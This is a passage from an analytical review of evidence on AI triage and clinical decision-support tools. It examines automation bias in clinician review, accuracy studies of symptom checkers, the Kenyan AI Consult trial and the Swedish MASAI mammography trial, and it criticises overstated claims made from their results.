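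This result contradicts the assumption that review can only remove errors, but it doesn't show that a service would be safer without clinicians. The questions came mostly from public exam collections that may have been in the underlying model's training data, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA had found sources it rated sufficient. The physicians could not examine a patient or look anything up. The AI's advantage would probably be smaller in a clinic.

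Showing the sources did not reliably help physicians spot mistakes. When physicians had the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of CORA's citations supported it. If they thought a citation did support CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, an auditor shouldn't accept "the tool shows its evidence" as proof that clinicians will catch its errors.

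Experts in other fields also give up correct judgements when AI gives them wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. GPs work under similar pressure when they have a morning's online requests to get through.

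Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI tool without having relied on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens by running an AI assistant in every consultation, including those where the doctor could not see it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the assistant and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, most of the agreement arose because the same cases misled both the doctors and the assistant, and telling doctors to trust the AI less would not fix that.

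Doctors using the assistant had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, and the assistant made consultations 10.7% longer. One author is affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the doctors working without the assistant had no reference materials. Neither this experiment nor the two before it can show whether patients end up healthier, but trials such as one in Kenya can test that.

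### What review can be expected to catch

In the earlier example of a million contacts, the tool wrongly reassured 1,000 people who were having an emergency. If reviewers caught 64.6% of these, about 350 would remain, and if they caught 34%, 660 would. Neither rate can be carried over from skin questions to triage, but the example shows how much depends on a number that a promise of "clinical review" leaves out. If *c* is the share of the tool's misses that reviewers catch and *d* is the share of its correct alarms that they wrongly downgrade, then:

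sensitivity after review = *Se* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *Se*) × *c*

If a tool has a sensitivity of 90%, and reviewers catch 34% of its misses but downgrade 4% of its correct alarms, the combined sensitivity is 89.8%, slightly worse than the tool alone.

Triage reviewers also have a harder job than the physicians in the experiment, who saw a wrong answer in one question out of eight. In the example, only one reassured contact in 892 is an emergency. A GP who reviewed 100 of these contacts a day would see a missed emergency about once every nine working days, after hundreds of correct results that gave them reason to trust the tool. Reviewers may also have a legal reason to agree with it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that US doctors who overrule AI are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

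A service can measure *c* directly. It could take written requests that the tool is known to under-triage, mix them into a copy of the normal queue, and count how many the reviewers upgrade while working at their usual speed. If they caught 200 of 300, the catch rate would be 67%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 72%. Planting such cases in the live queue would be more realistic but could delay a real patient. For a random sample of real requests, reviewers could record their own urgency rating before seeing the tool's, which would show how often the tool changes their minds and in which direction.

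## Accuracy studies in real patients

Researchers have to study the people who use a triage tool to learn how often it misses emergencies in practice. A sound study enrols everyone who opens the tool during a fixed period, including those who give up halfway. It records the tool's version number and advice before anyone acts on that advice. Clinicians who haven't seen the advice then apply the same reference standard to everyone, including people who were advised to stay at home.

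People who stay at home are the hardest to check. Most recover without leaving a medical record, so researchers have to phone them and search hospital and death records for anyone who doesn't answer. In the earlier example of a million contacts, 10,000 reassured people would include about 11 missed emergencies. Suppose researchers lose track of 500 of the 10,000, including four of the 11 who were in hospital or dead when researchers called. The study will then report seven missed emergencies instead of 11.

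A service can make the checking easier by first running the tool silently. Patients answer its questions, staff triage them as usual, and nobody sees the tool's advice until the study is over. The advice then can't affect who gets checked, which removes the main cause of verification bias. A silent study can't show whether people follow the advice, so the service would have to repeat the checks once the tool is live.

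### Four studies in almost eleven years

For the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage in real primary care patients published between January 2015 and November 2025. Only the four studies of rule-based tools mentioned earlier qualified.

| Country and tool | People checked | Reference standard | Main result |
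|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: national symptom checker | 877 | A nurse's triage in person | "Safe" advice for 97.6%, same urgency level for 53.7% |
| Canada: prototype on a waiting-room tablet | 581 | The treating doctor's diagnosis and plan | Right place of care for 73% |
| Netherlands: phone app | 126 of 4,456 users | A nurse's triage by phone | Same advice for 81% |
| United States: Covid-19 self-triage tool | 950 patients, 1,129 sessions | Emergency department visit within 48 hours | Flagged 14 of the 16 who went |

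The Canadian study came closest to the silent design. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, recruited patients in the waiting rooms of two emergency departments and several family practices. Patients never saw the tool's advice, and the doctors treating them did not know who was taking part. Two physicians, one of whom had designed the tool, later used the doctors' notes to judge how urgent each problem had been, without seeing the tool's advice.

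This was the tool mentioned earlier, whose perfect score was based on ten emergencies. Chan and colleagues put potentially harmful under-triage at 2%, because the tool told nine of the 581 patients to stay at home when they had an urgent problem. But only 116 patients had urgent problems, so the tool wrongly told about 8% of them to stay at home. Of the 71 patients it told to stay at home, about one in eight had an urgent problem.

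The tool was also more accurate than the patients, who had chosen the right place of care 58% of the time. This comparison was unfair to the patients because everyone in the study had gone to a hospital or a family doctor. No patient could get credit for rightly staying at home, and the 92 who could have stayed there all counted as wrong. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the tool would perform among people who choose to stay at home, some of whom are bound to use a national app.

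In *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application*, the Dutch researchers Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues (2018) asked people using the app at home whether a nurse could phone them. Nurses then triaged 126 people for the problem they had entered. The app had told 43 of them that they didn't need to call a doctor. The nurses thought that 14 of those 43 should call, though none had life-threatening symptoms. The app and the nurses used the same underlying triage rules, so an independent standard might have revealed more disagreement.

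In the American study, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. They count as false alarms under that study's standard, although some may have needed to go but stayed at home. The sensitivity of 87.5% is based on only 16 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 98.5%.

Alamoudi and colleagues combined the other three studies and got a "safe" rate of 90.8%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 99.5%. They call this figure exploratory because the three studies defined "safe" differently. It comes from 1,303 patients, whereas English practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025. They rated all three studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the studies selected patients.

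None of the four studies measured harm directly. The review reports that no study found a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but its table lists adverse events as "not assessed" for all four.

The review left out hospital studies. In one of them, *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024) set out to test the safety of self-triage among emergency patients in Switzerland.

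### What "safe" meant in Finland

Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024), in *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, tested the 2018 version of Omaolo, Finland's national symptom checker, at 18 health centres. Patients answered its questions on arrival. A nurse then triaged every patient and recorded a decision before seeing Omaolo's recommendation. The results vary widely depending on what counts as a good answer.

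| What counts as a good answer | Patients out of 877 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except non-urgent or self-care advice for a patient the nurse judged urgent (the study's "safe") | 856 | 97.6% |
| At least as urgent as the nurse's decision | 726 | 82.8% |
| The nurse's level or one level more urgent | 584 | 66.6% |
| The nurse's level exactly | 471 | 53.7% |

Omaolo under-triaged 151 patients (17.2%), but the study counted only 21 of them as potentially unsafe. Under its definition, no advice to the 533 patients whom the nurses judged non-urgent could count as unsafe. A program that told all 877 patients to look after themselves would have scored 61% for safety. Dividing the 21 cases by the 344 patients whom the nurses judged urgent gives an unsafe rate of 6.1% instead of 2.4%. The rate was higher still for some complaints, such as mouth or dental symptoms, for which 85% of the advice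 to 62 patients was counted as safe.

A stricter definition, like the one in the Babylon study, can have the same flaw. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (2021) used such a definition to test symptom checkers on written cases. The checkers scored 100% on self-care cases because there was no level less urgent than self-care. Leaving those cases out lowers the overall score from 82.6% to 74.7%.

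Under the Finnish definition, a tool that under-triages more patients can still get a higher "safe" score. Liu and colleagues compare their results with a separate study of the symptom checker Ada in 378 walk-in patients. (The systematic review mistakenly places both tools in the Finnish study.) Ada under-triaged 8.9% of patients, about half Omaolo's rate, yet its "safe" score was lower, at 94.7%. The patients and triage scales differed, so these figures can't establish which tool is better.

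Liu and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 69.2%. With 344 urgent patients out of 877, those figures would give a positive predictive value of about 57% and a negative predictive value of about 74%, but the paper reports 49.4% and 59.5%. No base rate could produce all four figures from one two-by-two table, so an auditor would have to recalculate them from the full grid of nurse and tool ratings. The overall correlation between the tool and the nurses was 0.089, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. For most symptoms, the researchers describe the tool's predictions as "slightly better than random guessing".

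A panel reviewed the 21 potentially unsafe cases and found no sign that Omaolo had endangered anyone. Five of the panel's nine members worked on developing or producing Omaolo, though the paper calls the panel external. The study collected no medical records and did not follow up with patients, so the panel could not know whether any of the 21 patients had been harmed.

The study also probably included few emergencies. About seven in ten patients had phoned the health centre before coming in, and people too ill to answer the questions would not have taken part. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, the study's protocol, left rare and acute cases to a later test with vignettes. The 97.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about emergencies. Liu and colleagues nonetheless write that the safety results "have been crucial for the continuation" of the service.

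### Who the figures leave out

None of the four studies in the review reported accuracy separately for any social group. The Finnish researchers did not record age or sex, and they excluded people who had trouble using a mouse or tablet. The American researchers recorded race and type of insurance but did not use them to compare accuracy. No study measured patients' digital skills.

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a tool catches 92% of emergencies in nine-tenths of its users and 72% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is 90%. According to *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care*, earlier research found that people who use such tools tend to be younger, female and of higher socioeconomic status. A study that recruits whoever already uses the tool will therefore include few of the older and poorer patients whom a national rollout would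 add.

Checking accuracy in each group takes many more patients, just as checking it for each illness does. Researchers can recruit extra people from small groups and then weight the results to match the population.

A subgroup analysis can also miss a real difference if it includes too few patients. *Appropriateness and Utility of a Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of Ada in Portugal, reports that the quality of Ada's urgency advice did not differ significantly by sex or age. But doctors had judged the advice for only 161 patients. If these were split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

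### Google's SymptomAI

The review found no eligible study of a language model. Google's SymptomAI study, described earlier, tested one on a much larger scale, but for diagnosis rather than triage. Of the 40,000 Fitbit users who enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation. Three family physicians assessed 517 of the 1,228 cases with a reported diagnosis.

For each case, two of the physicians read the conversation with the AI's suggestions removed and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third then checked all three lists against the reported diagnosis without knowing which was the AI's. The AI's lists were more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. The AI's list contained the reported diagnosis when a physician's did not about 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

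This is good evidence that the AI made better use of a transcript than these three physicians did, but not that it would do better than a doctor who could talk to the patient. The physicians could not question or examine the patients, and the AI had conducted the interviews. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, because the AI also did better in conversations that the physicians thought contained enough information. A doctor might still have asked about something missing from the transcript.

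Overall, the AI's top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in 77.7% of cases. Breda and colleagues checked whether this accuracy would hold for other people. They first compared participants who had reported a diagnosis with the whole study population and found only small differences in age, sex, weight and type of illness. A statistical model could barely predict from these characteristics who would report a diagnosis. They then ran the AI on survey answers from 1,509 members of a general US panel, where its top-five accuracy was 72.6%.

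Neither check covers people who never saw a doctor. Everyone in the panel had a diagnosis too. In the first check, the type of illness for participants without a diagnosis must have come from the AI's own suggestions, which is circular. The comparison also left out how ill people were, which is probably the main factor in whether someone sees a doctor. The study can't rule out that the AI's top five suggestions were right for 60% of the other 12,689 participants, which would make its accuracy across all 13,917 about 62%.

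The researchers also excluded very short conversations and those that another AI model classified as having too little information for a medical assessment. In a live service, the people in those conversations would still need advice. Some participants already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which may have helped them mention the right details.

A list of five diagnoses that includes the right one may still be little help with triage. A list with both heartburn and a heart attack on it would count as correct for a patient with either condition, though only the heart attack needs emergency care.

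*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was smaller but had more careful follow-up. In it, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 90% of cases. The doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the final diagnoses.

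The clinic's staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. A physician watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. Brodeur and colleagues also required patients to use a computer or similar device instead of a phone, and excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

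Much larger studies use old hospital records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on the records of 39,375 emergency department patients. A model given a completed record, like one given a finished vignette, doesn't have to interview the patient. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models that received the information bit by bit, as a conversation would reveal it. Every model agreed less well with the correct triage level than when it had the full record. On 50 simulated conversations, three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, while the best model scored 0.295. Accuracy on completed records is therefore weak evidence about a tool that has to interview the patient itself.

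### What patients in Portugal did next

Research on health chatbots and symptom assessment mostly covers what people intend to do, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tracked what adults did after using Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Participants recorded their plans before and after the assessment. The researchers then looked for CUF visits over the next 14 days and emailed a survey to people who had none.

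Of the 33,746 people CUF invited, 1,470 enrolled, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. Users had to share their report with a CUF doctor to enrol, so people who already wanted an appointment were more likely to do so. Three senior doctors judged what care each patient had needed, without seeing Ada's advice or the patient's plans. Among 382 patients who did not go to an emergency department, 29.8% had planned appropriate care and 64.4% ended up getting it.

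Most of that improvement came after the assessment. Among the 363 patients with plans recorded at both points, the share planning appropriate care rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% after they read Ada's report. The app then showed them buttons for booking appointments, including same-day and video consultations. Cotte and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the booking options.

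The doctors could not judge 50 people who had stayed at home, because there were no notes to read. Cotte and colleagues argue that leaving them out probably made the results look worse, since staying at home is often the right choice. The share getting appropriate care would be about 69% if all 50 were right to stay at home, and about 57% if none were. A missed emergency would also be hardest to detect in this group.

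Ada's *Care utilization* page instead advertises that 38.5% (37 of 96) of patients who had planned an emergency department visit chose less urgent care after one assessment. Another 93 people made emergency department visits they had not planned, so the total rose from 96 planned visits to 152 actual visits. The paper's discussion refers to "reduced specialist and emergency visits", but its results contradict this for emergency care.

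The rise may have been good for patients. Doctors reviewed 132 emergency visits and judged 95 appropriate, including 54 by people who had not planned to go. But a health service that bought the tool to relieve its emergency departments would draw the wrong conclusion from the 38.5%.

Of 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five (2.4%) later needed observation in an emergency department. The true number could be higher because CUF's records don't include admissions to public hospitals. Many patients choose public hospitals because private ones require a large deposit.

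The study was not independent. Several of the researchers worked for Ada, including the one who ran the statistical analysis, and most of the others worked for CUF, which had built the tool into its app. CUF's statisticians audited the analysis, and the German government helped fund the work. The study also had no control group, so Cotte and colleagues can't tell how many people would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms got better or worse.

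## Randomised trials that measure what happens to patients

A randomised trial has the control group that the Portuguese study of Ada lacked. Researchers assign the tool at random, then count outcomes such as complications, hospital admissions and deaths in each group.

A more accurate tool may not change what happens to patients. Someone has to act on its advice, an effective treatment has to be available, and treatment at that stage has to make a difference. Most people with coughs, rashes and fevers recover whatever advice they get. Even doctors may gain little from an accurate tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial with written cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could use it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%.

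Finding more disease doesn't guarantee better health either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. One study found a third more in situ cancers, which have not spread from where they began and may never do so, after screening services introduced the software. That rise could have been due to chance, and the study found no matching rise in invasive cancers. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues write that its use in screening could not be justified.

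### Randomising clinicians in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports one of the few trials to follow patients after a language model was introduced into ordinary primary care. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, checks the notes as the clinical officer types them and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The tool advises a clinician who is already seeing the patient, so the trial did not test triage.

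The researchers could not sensibly toss a coin for each patient, because a clinician who learned something from the AI with one patient would use it with the next. They randomised 103 clinical officers instead, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and each patient belonged to the group of the clinician they saw. This is cluster randomisation. It requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

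design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056. Ninety patients of one clinician therefore provide as much information as 60 unrelated patients. With 900 patients per clinician, the design effect would be about 6, and the 900 would provide only as much information as about 150 unrelated patients. Recruiting more clinicians thus helps much more than recruiting more patients for each one. The same applies to a triage trial that randomises GP practices.

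The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

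### When the adjusted result points the other way

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

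An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 32 of 1,500 (2.1%) |

Patients do better with AI in both clinics, but the AI group looks worse overall because more of its patients attended Clinic A, where treatment fails more often. The Kenyan groups were just as uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline 90 did with AI and 585 without. Adjusting for clinicians can also shift the result, because a clinician with 400 patients counts four times as much as one with 100 in the raw rates, but the statistical model weights them more equally.

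The adjustment suits the trial's design, and the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. But the adjustment reverses the direction of the overall estimate, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model, and the interval still includes no effect. The trial therefore doesn't support a supplier's claim that AI Consult cuts treatment failures by 23%, or a critic's claim that it raised them from 2.0% to 2.2%.

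Even a small number of missing patients matters when failures are rare. Researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group, which together make up about 1% of the 9,691 patients but equal nearly half the number of failures (196). They also excluded 254 visits from the main analysis for departing from the protocol, though they describe that analysis as intention-to-treat, which normally keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

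Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 prevented to one caused. They conclude that any benefit is "probably modest". That fits the best estimate, but preventing 13 would be a large benefit when only about 20 patients in 1,000 have a treatment failure. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

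### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The trial's main outcome was what happened to patients. Its process measures, which record what clinicians did or wrote, looked much better. In an expert review of notes from 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan.

These clinicians could also copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, which would improve the notes even if the patient's care stayed the same. Several measures closer to care did not clearly change, including correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

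Penda had reported similar improvements a year earlier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, and again compared clinicians who had access to AI Consult with those who did not. Physicians who read the records of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group they came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Korom and colleagues projected that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000.

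Those are errors that a physician could see in a record. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could have been due to chance, and about 61% of patients did not respond. The study was not independent, because OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded it, chose the physicians who rated the records and employed several of the authors. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the records and 22% when GPT-4.1 did, so an auditor should be wary of letting one language model grade notes that another helped to write.

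The two Kenyan studies are compatible. Korom and colleagues found one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 72 per 1,000. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. That effect is well inside the trial's interval and far too small for the trial to detect. Nobody knows whether one in 50 is right, but a large fall in recorded errors can plausibly produce a tiny change in outcomes when most patients recover anyway.

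Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. They fully followed only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed in the trial, though the experts rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed an older version of the tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They found that 99% of its management advice matched local guidelines, but that clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. In the same review, 7.8% of the tool's responses were judged potentially harmful, so matching the guidelines did not show that the tool was safe.

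### Rare harms

According to the discussion section of the Kenyan trial, the lack of a difference between the groups does not prove equal safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had set no limit in advance on how much extra harm would be acceptable. The abstract nevertheless states that AI assistance "was safe". In the analysed groups, 14 patients with AI and 17 without it died or were hospitalised. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the odds of death or hospitalisation by more than two-thirds or nearly doubling them.

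Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions. By a standard calculation, if 3.65 patients in 1,000 die or go into hospital, researchers would need about 120,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one quarter, before allowing for clustering. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it provides little evidence about the patients a triage service most needs to identify.

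### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction" in Sweden

A trial that finds no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority trial addresses this by setting a margin in advance, the largest loss that would be acceptable in return for some other benefit. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

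The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used this design with 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored every image from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 had two readers. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The number of readings fell by 44%. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The researchers weighed the risk of missed cancers against the radiologists' workload and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. At the control group's rate, that is up to about 350 more interval cancers per million women.

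Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper end of the interval was below the margin of 1.2.

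Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presented the ratio of 0.88 as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93) but omitted the confidence interval, which runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference was 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Lång and colleagues had planned to test, as a secondary hypothesis, whether AI was better, but these results do not establish that it was. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

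Other reports went further. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, wrote that the researchers had noted "significant decreases" in interval cancers. According to a caption in Burge (2026), *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate*, women screened with AI had a 12% lower chance of a breast cancer diagnosis over the following years. When the cancers found at screening are included, more women were diagnosed in the AI group, about 420 compared with 355, so the caption could mislead a reader into thinking that AI prevents cancer.

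The trial's result instead supports the claim that AI-supported reading reduced the number of readings by 44%, with an interval cancer rate that was probably no more than 18% higher than that of double reading and may have been lower. The trial only narrowly met its non-inferiority margin. By the usual approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper confidence limit past it. Because there were so few interval cancers, the AI group needed about 11% fewer than the control group to meet the margin.

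### More cancers found, but few fewer missed

The evidence of better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it:

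338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that a later round would have found at a more advanced stage. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

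The expert panel considers a benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But in the first 80,000 women, in situ cancers rose from 38 to 60, which Lång and colleagues thought could point to overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint in any of the trial's three main analyses. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because finding cancers early should leave fewer to find later.

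### What a triage trial would have to count

MASAI could count missed cancers because of how Swedish screening works. The programme invites every woman aged 40 to 74, and the trial applied no exclusion criteria. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, only 127 opted out. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so nobody could steer higher-risk women towards one method. The trial looked for a single disease that pathologists can confirm, and a regional cancer registry could record it whatever score the AI had given, which greatly reduces verification bias. But at least one radiologist read every image, so the trial provides no evidence about software that clears people without a radiologist.

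A triage tool has to recognise dozens of emergencies, and no single registry covers them all. A trial could still copy much of MASAI's design:

- Randomise practices, because patients at one practice share the same receptionists and appointments.
- Follow everyone registered at each practice, including those who phone or walk in, because the tool may change who asks for help and how.
- List the serious conditions in advance, and search hospital and death records for them after every contact.
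- Have clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in decide whether the first contact should have led to urgent care.

The trial would need to be large. If the tool and usual triage were equally good, it would need about 470 missed emergencies in each group for an 80% chance of meeting a 20% margin. If usual triage misses one emergency per 1,000 contacts, that means about 940,000 contacts in total, before allowing for clustering. English practices receive millions of online requests a month, so a trial this size is feasible if enough practices take part, perhaps with the tool introduced to them in random order. But a 20% margin would allow up to 200 more missed emergencies per million contacts, and halving it to 10% would make the trial almost four times as large.

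As of early December 2026, no completed randomised trial of patient-facing AI triage appears to have used missed emergencies as its main outcome. The English study *AI triage in general practice* has some of the elements such a trial needs. It compares 20 practices that add AI triage to Patchs, an online consultation system, with 20 that use Patchs without it. The University of Manchester's *'AI Triage Impact' Research Protocol* (2024) randomly assigns practices to get AI triage immediately or later.

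The study mainly compares how long practices take to complete urgent requests, which measures delay but not missed illness. An auditor should ask how requests were classed as urgent. If the tool's own rating was used, a heart attack it rated as routine would be left out of the comparison. The study was due to finish in April 2026, but its entry on the trial registry ISRCTN lists no results. Another registered study with the same contact researcher, listed by Veeva, is expected to include 226,821 patients but does not assign practices at random.

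*Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a symptom checker among walk-in patients in German emergency departments. The trial examined how patients and physicians interacted, and the patients had all already decided to go to hospital.

A trial on this scale may also finish after the tool has changed. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the software, and its main result came out almost five years after the first participant enrolled. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on the same images and compare the results with the known outcomes. A triage service can't fully do the same with stored conversations, because they contain only the patients' answers to the old version's questions.

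## The harm done by false reassurance

False reassurance occurs when a wrong or over-trusted all-clear leads a patient or clinician to delay care. A trial that counted missed emergencies would not measure how much harm they did, because someone who ignores a wrong all-clear and calls an ambulance is not harmed by it. False reassurance can delay care in three ways.

A person who needs care today may stay at home on the tool's advice. The tool in the earlier example would put 1,000 people at this risk in every million contacts. Another person may get the right advice today but ignore a new or worsening symptom weeks later because the earlier all-clear still seems to apply. An accuracy study would count that all-clear as correct. Staff can also give too little attention to a patient the tool has ranked low, for example by phoning them back last or asking fewer questions, even if the patient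 was never reassured.

Much of the research on false reassurance concerns cancer, where delays last weeks or months. It can show how people respond to an all-clear, but it is poor evidence about emergencies in which a few hours matter.

### What patients say

*Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviews 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about a possible cancer symptom and received an all-clear. Fourteen were qualitative and relied mainly on interviews, and half of all the studies had 45 participants or fewer. Patients gave two main explanations for waiting to seek help when symptoms returned or new ones appeared. Some were over-reassured and assumed the new symptom was as harmless as the old one. Others felt the doctor had dismissed them the first time and didn't want to look like hypochondriacs.

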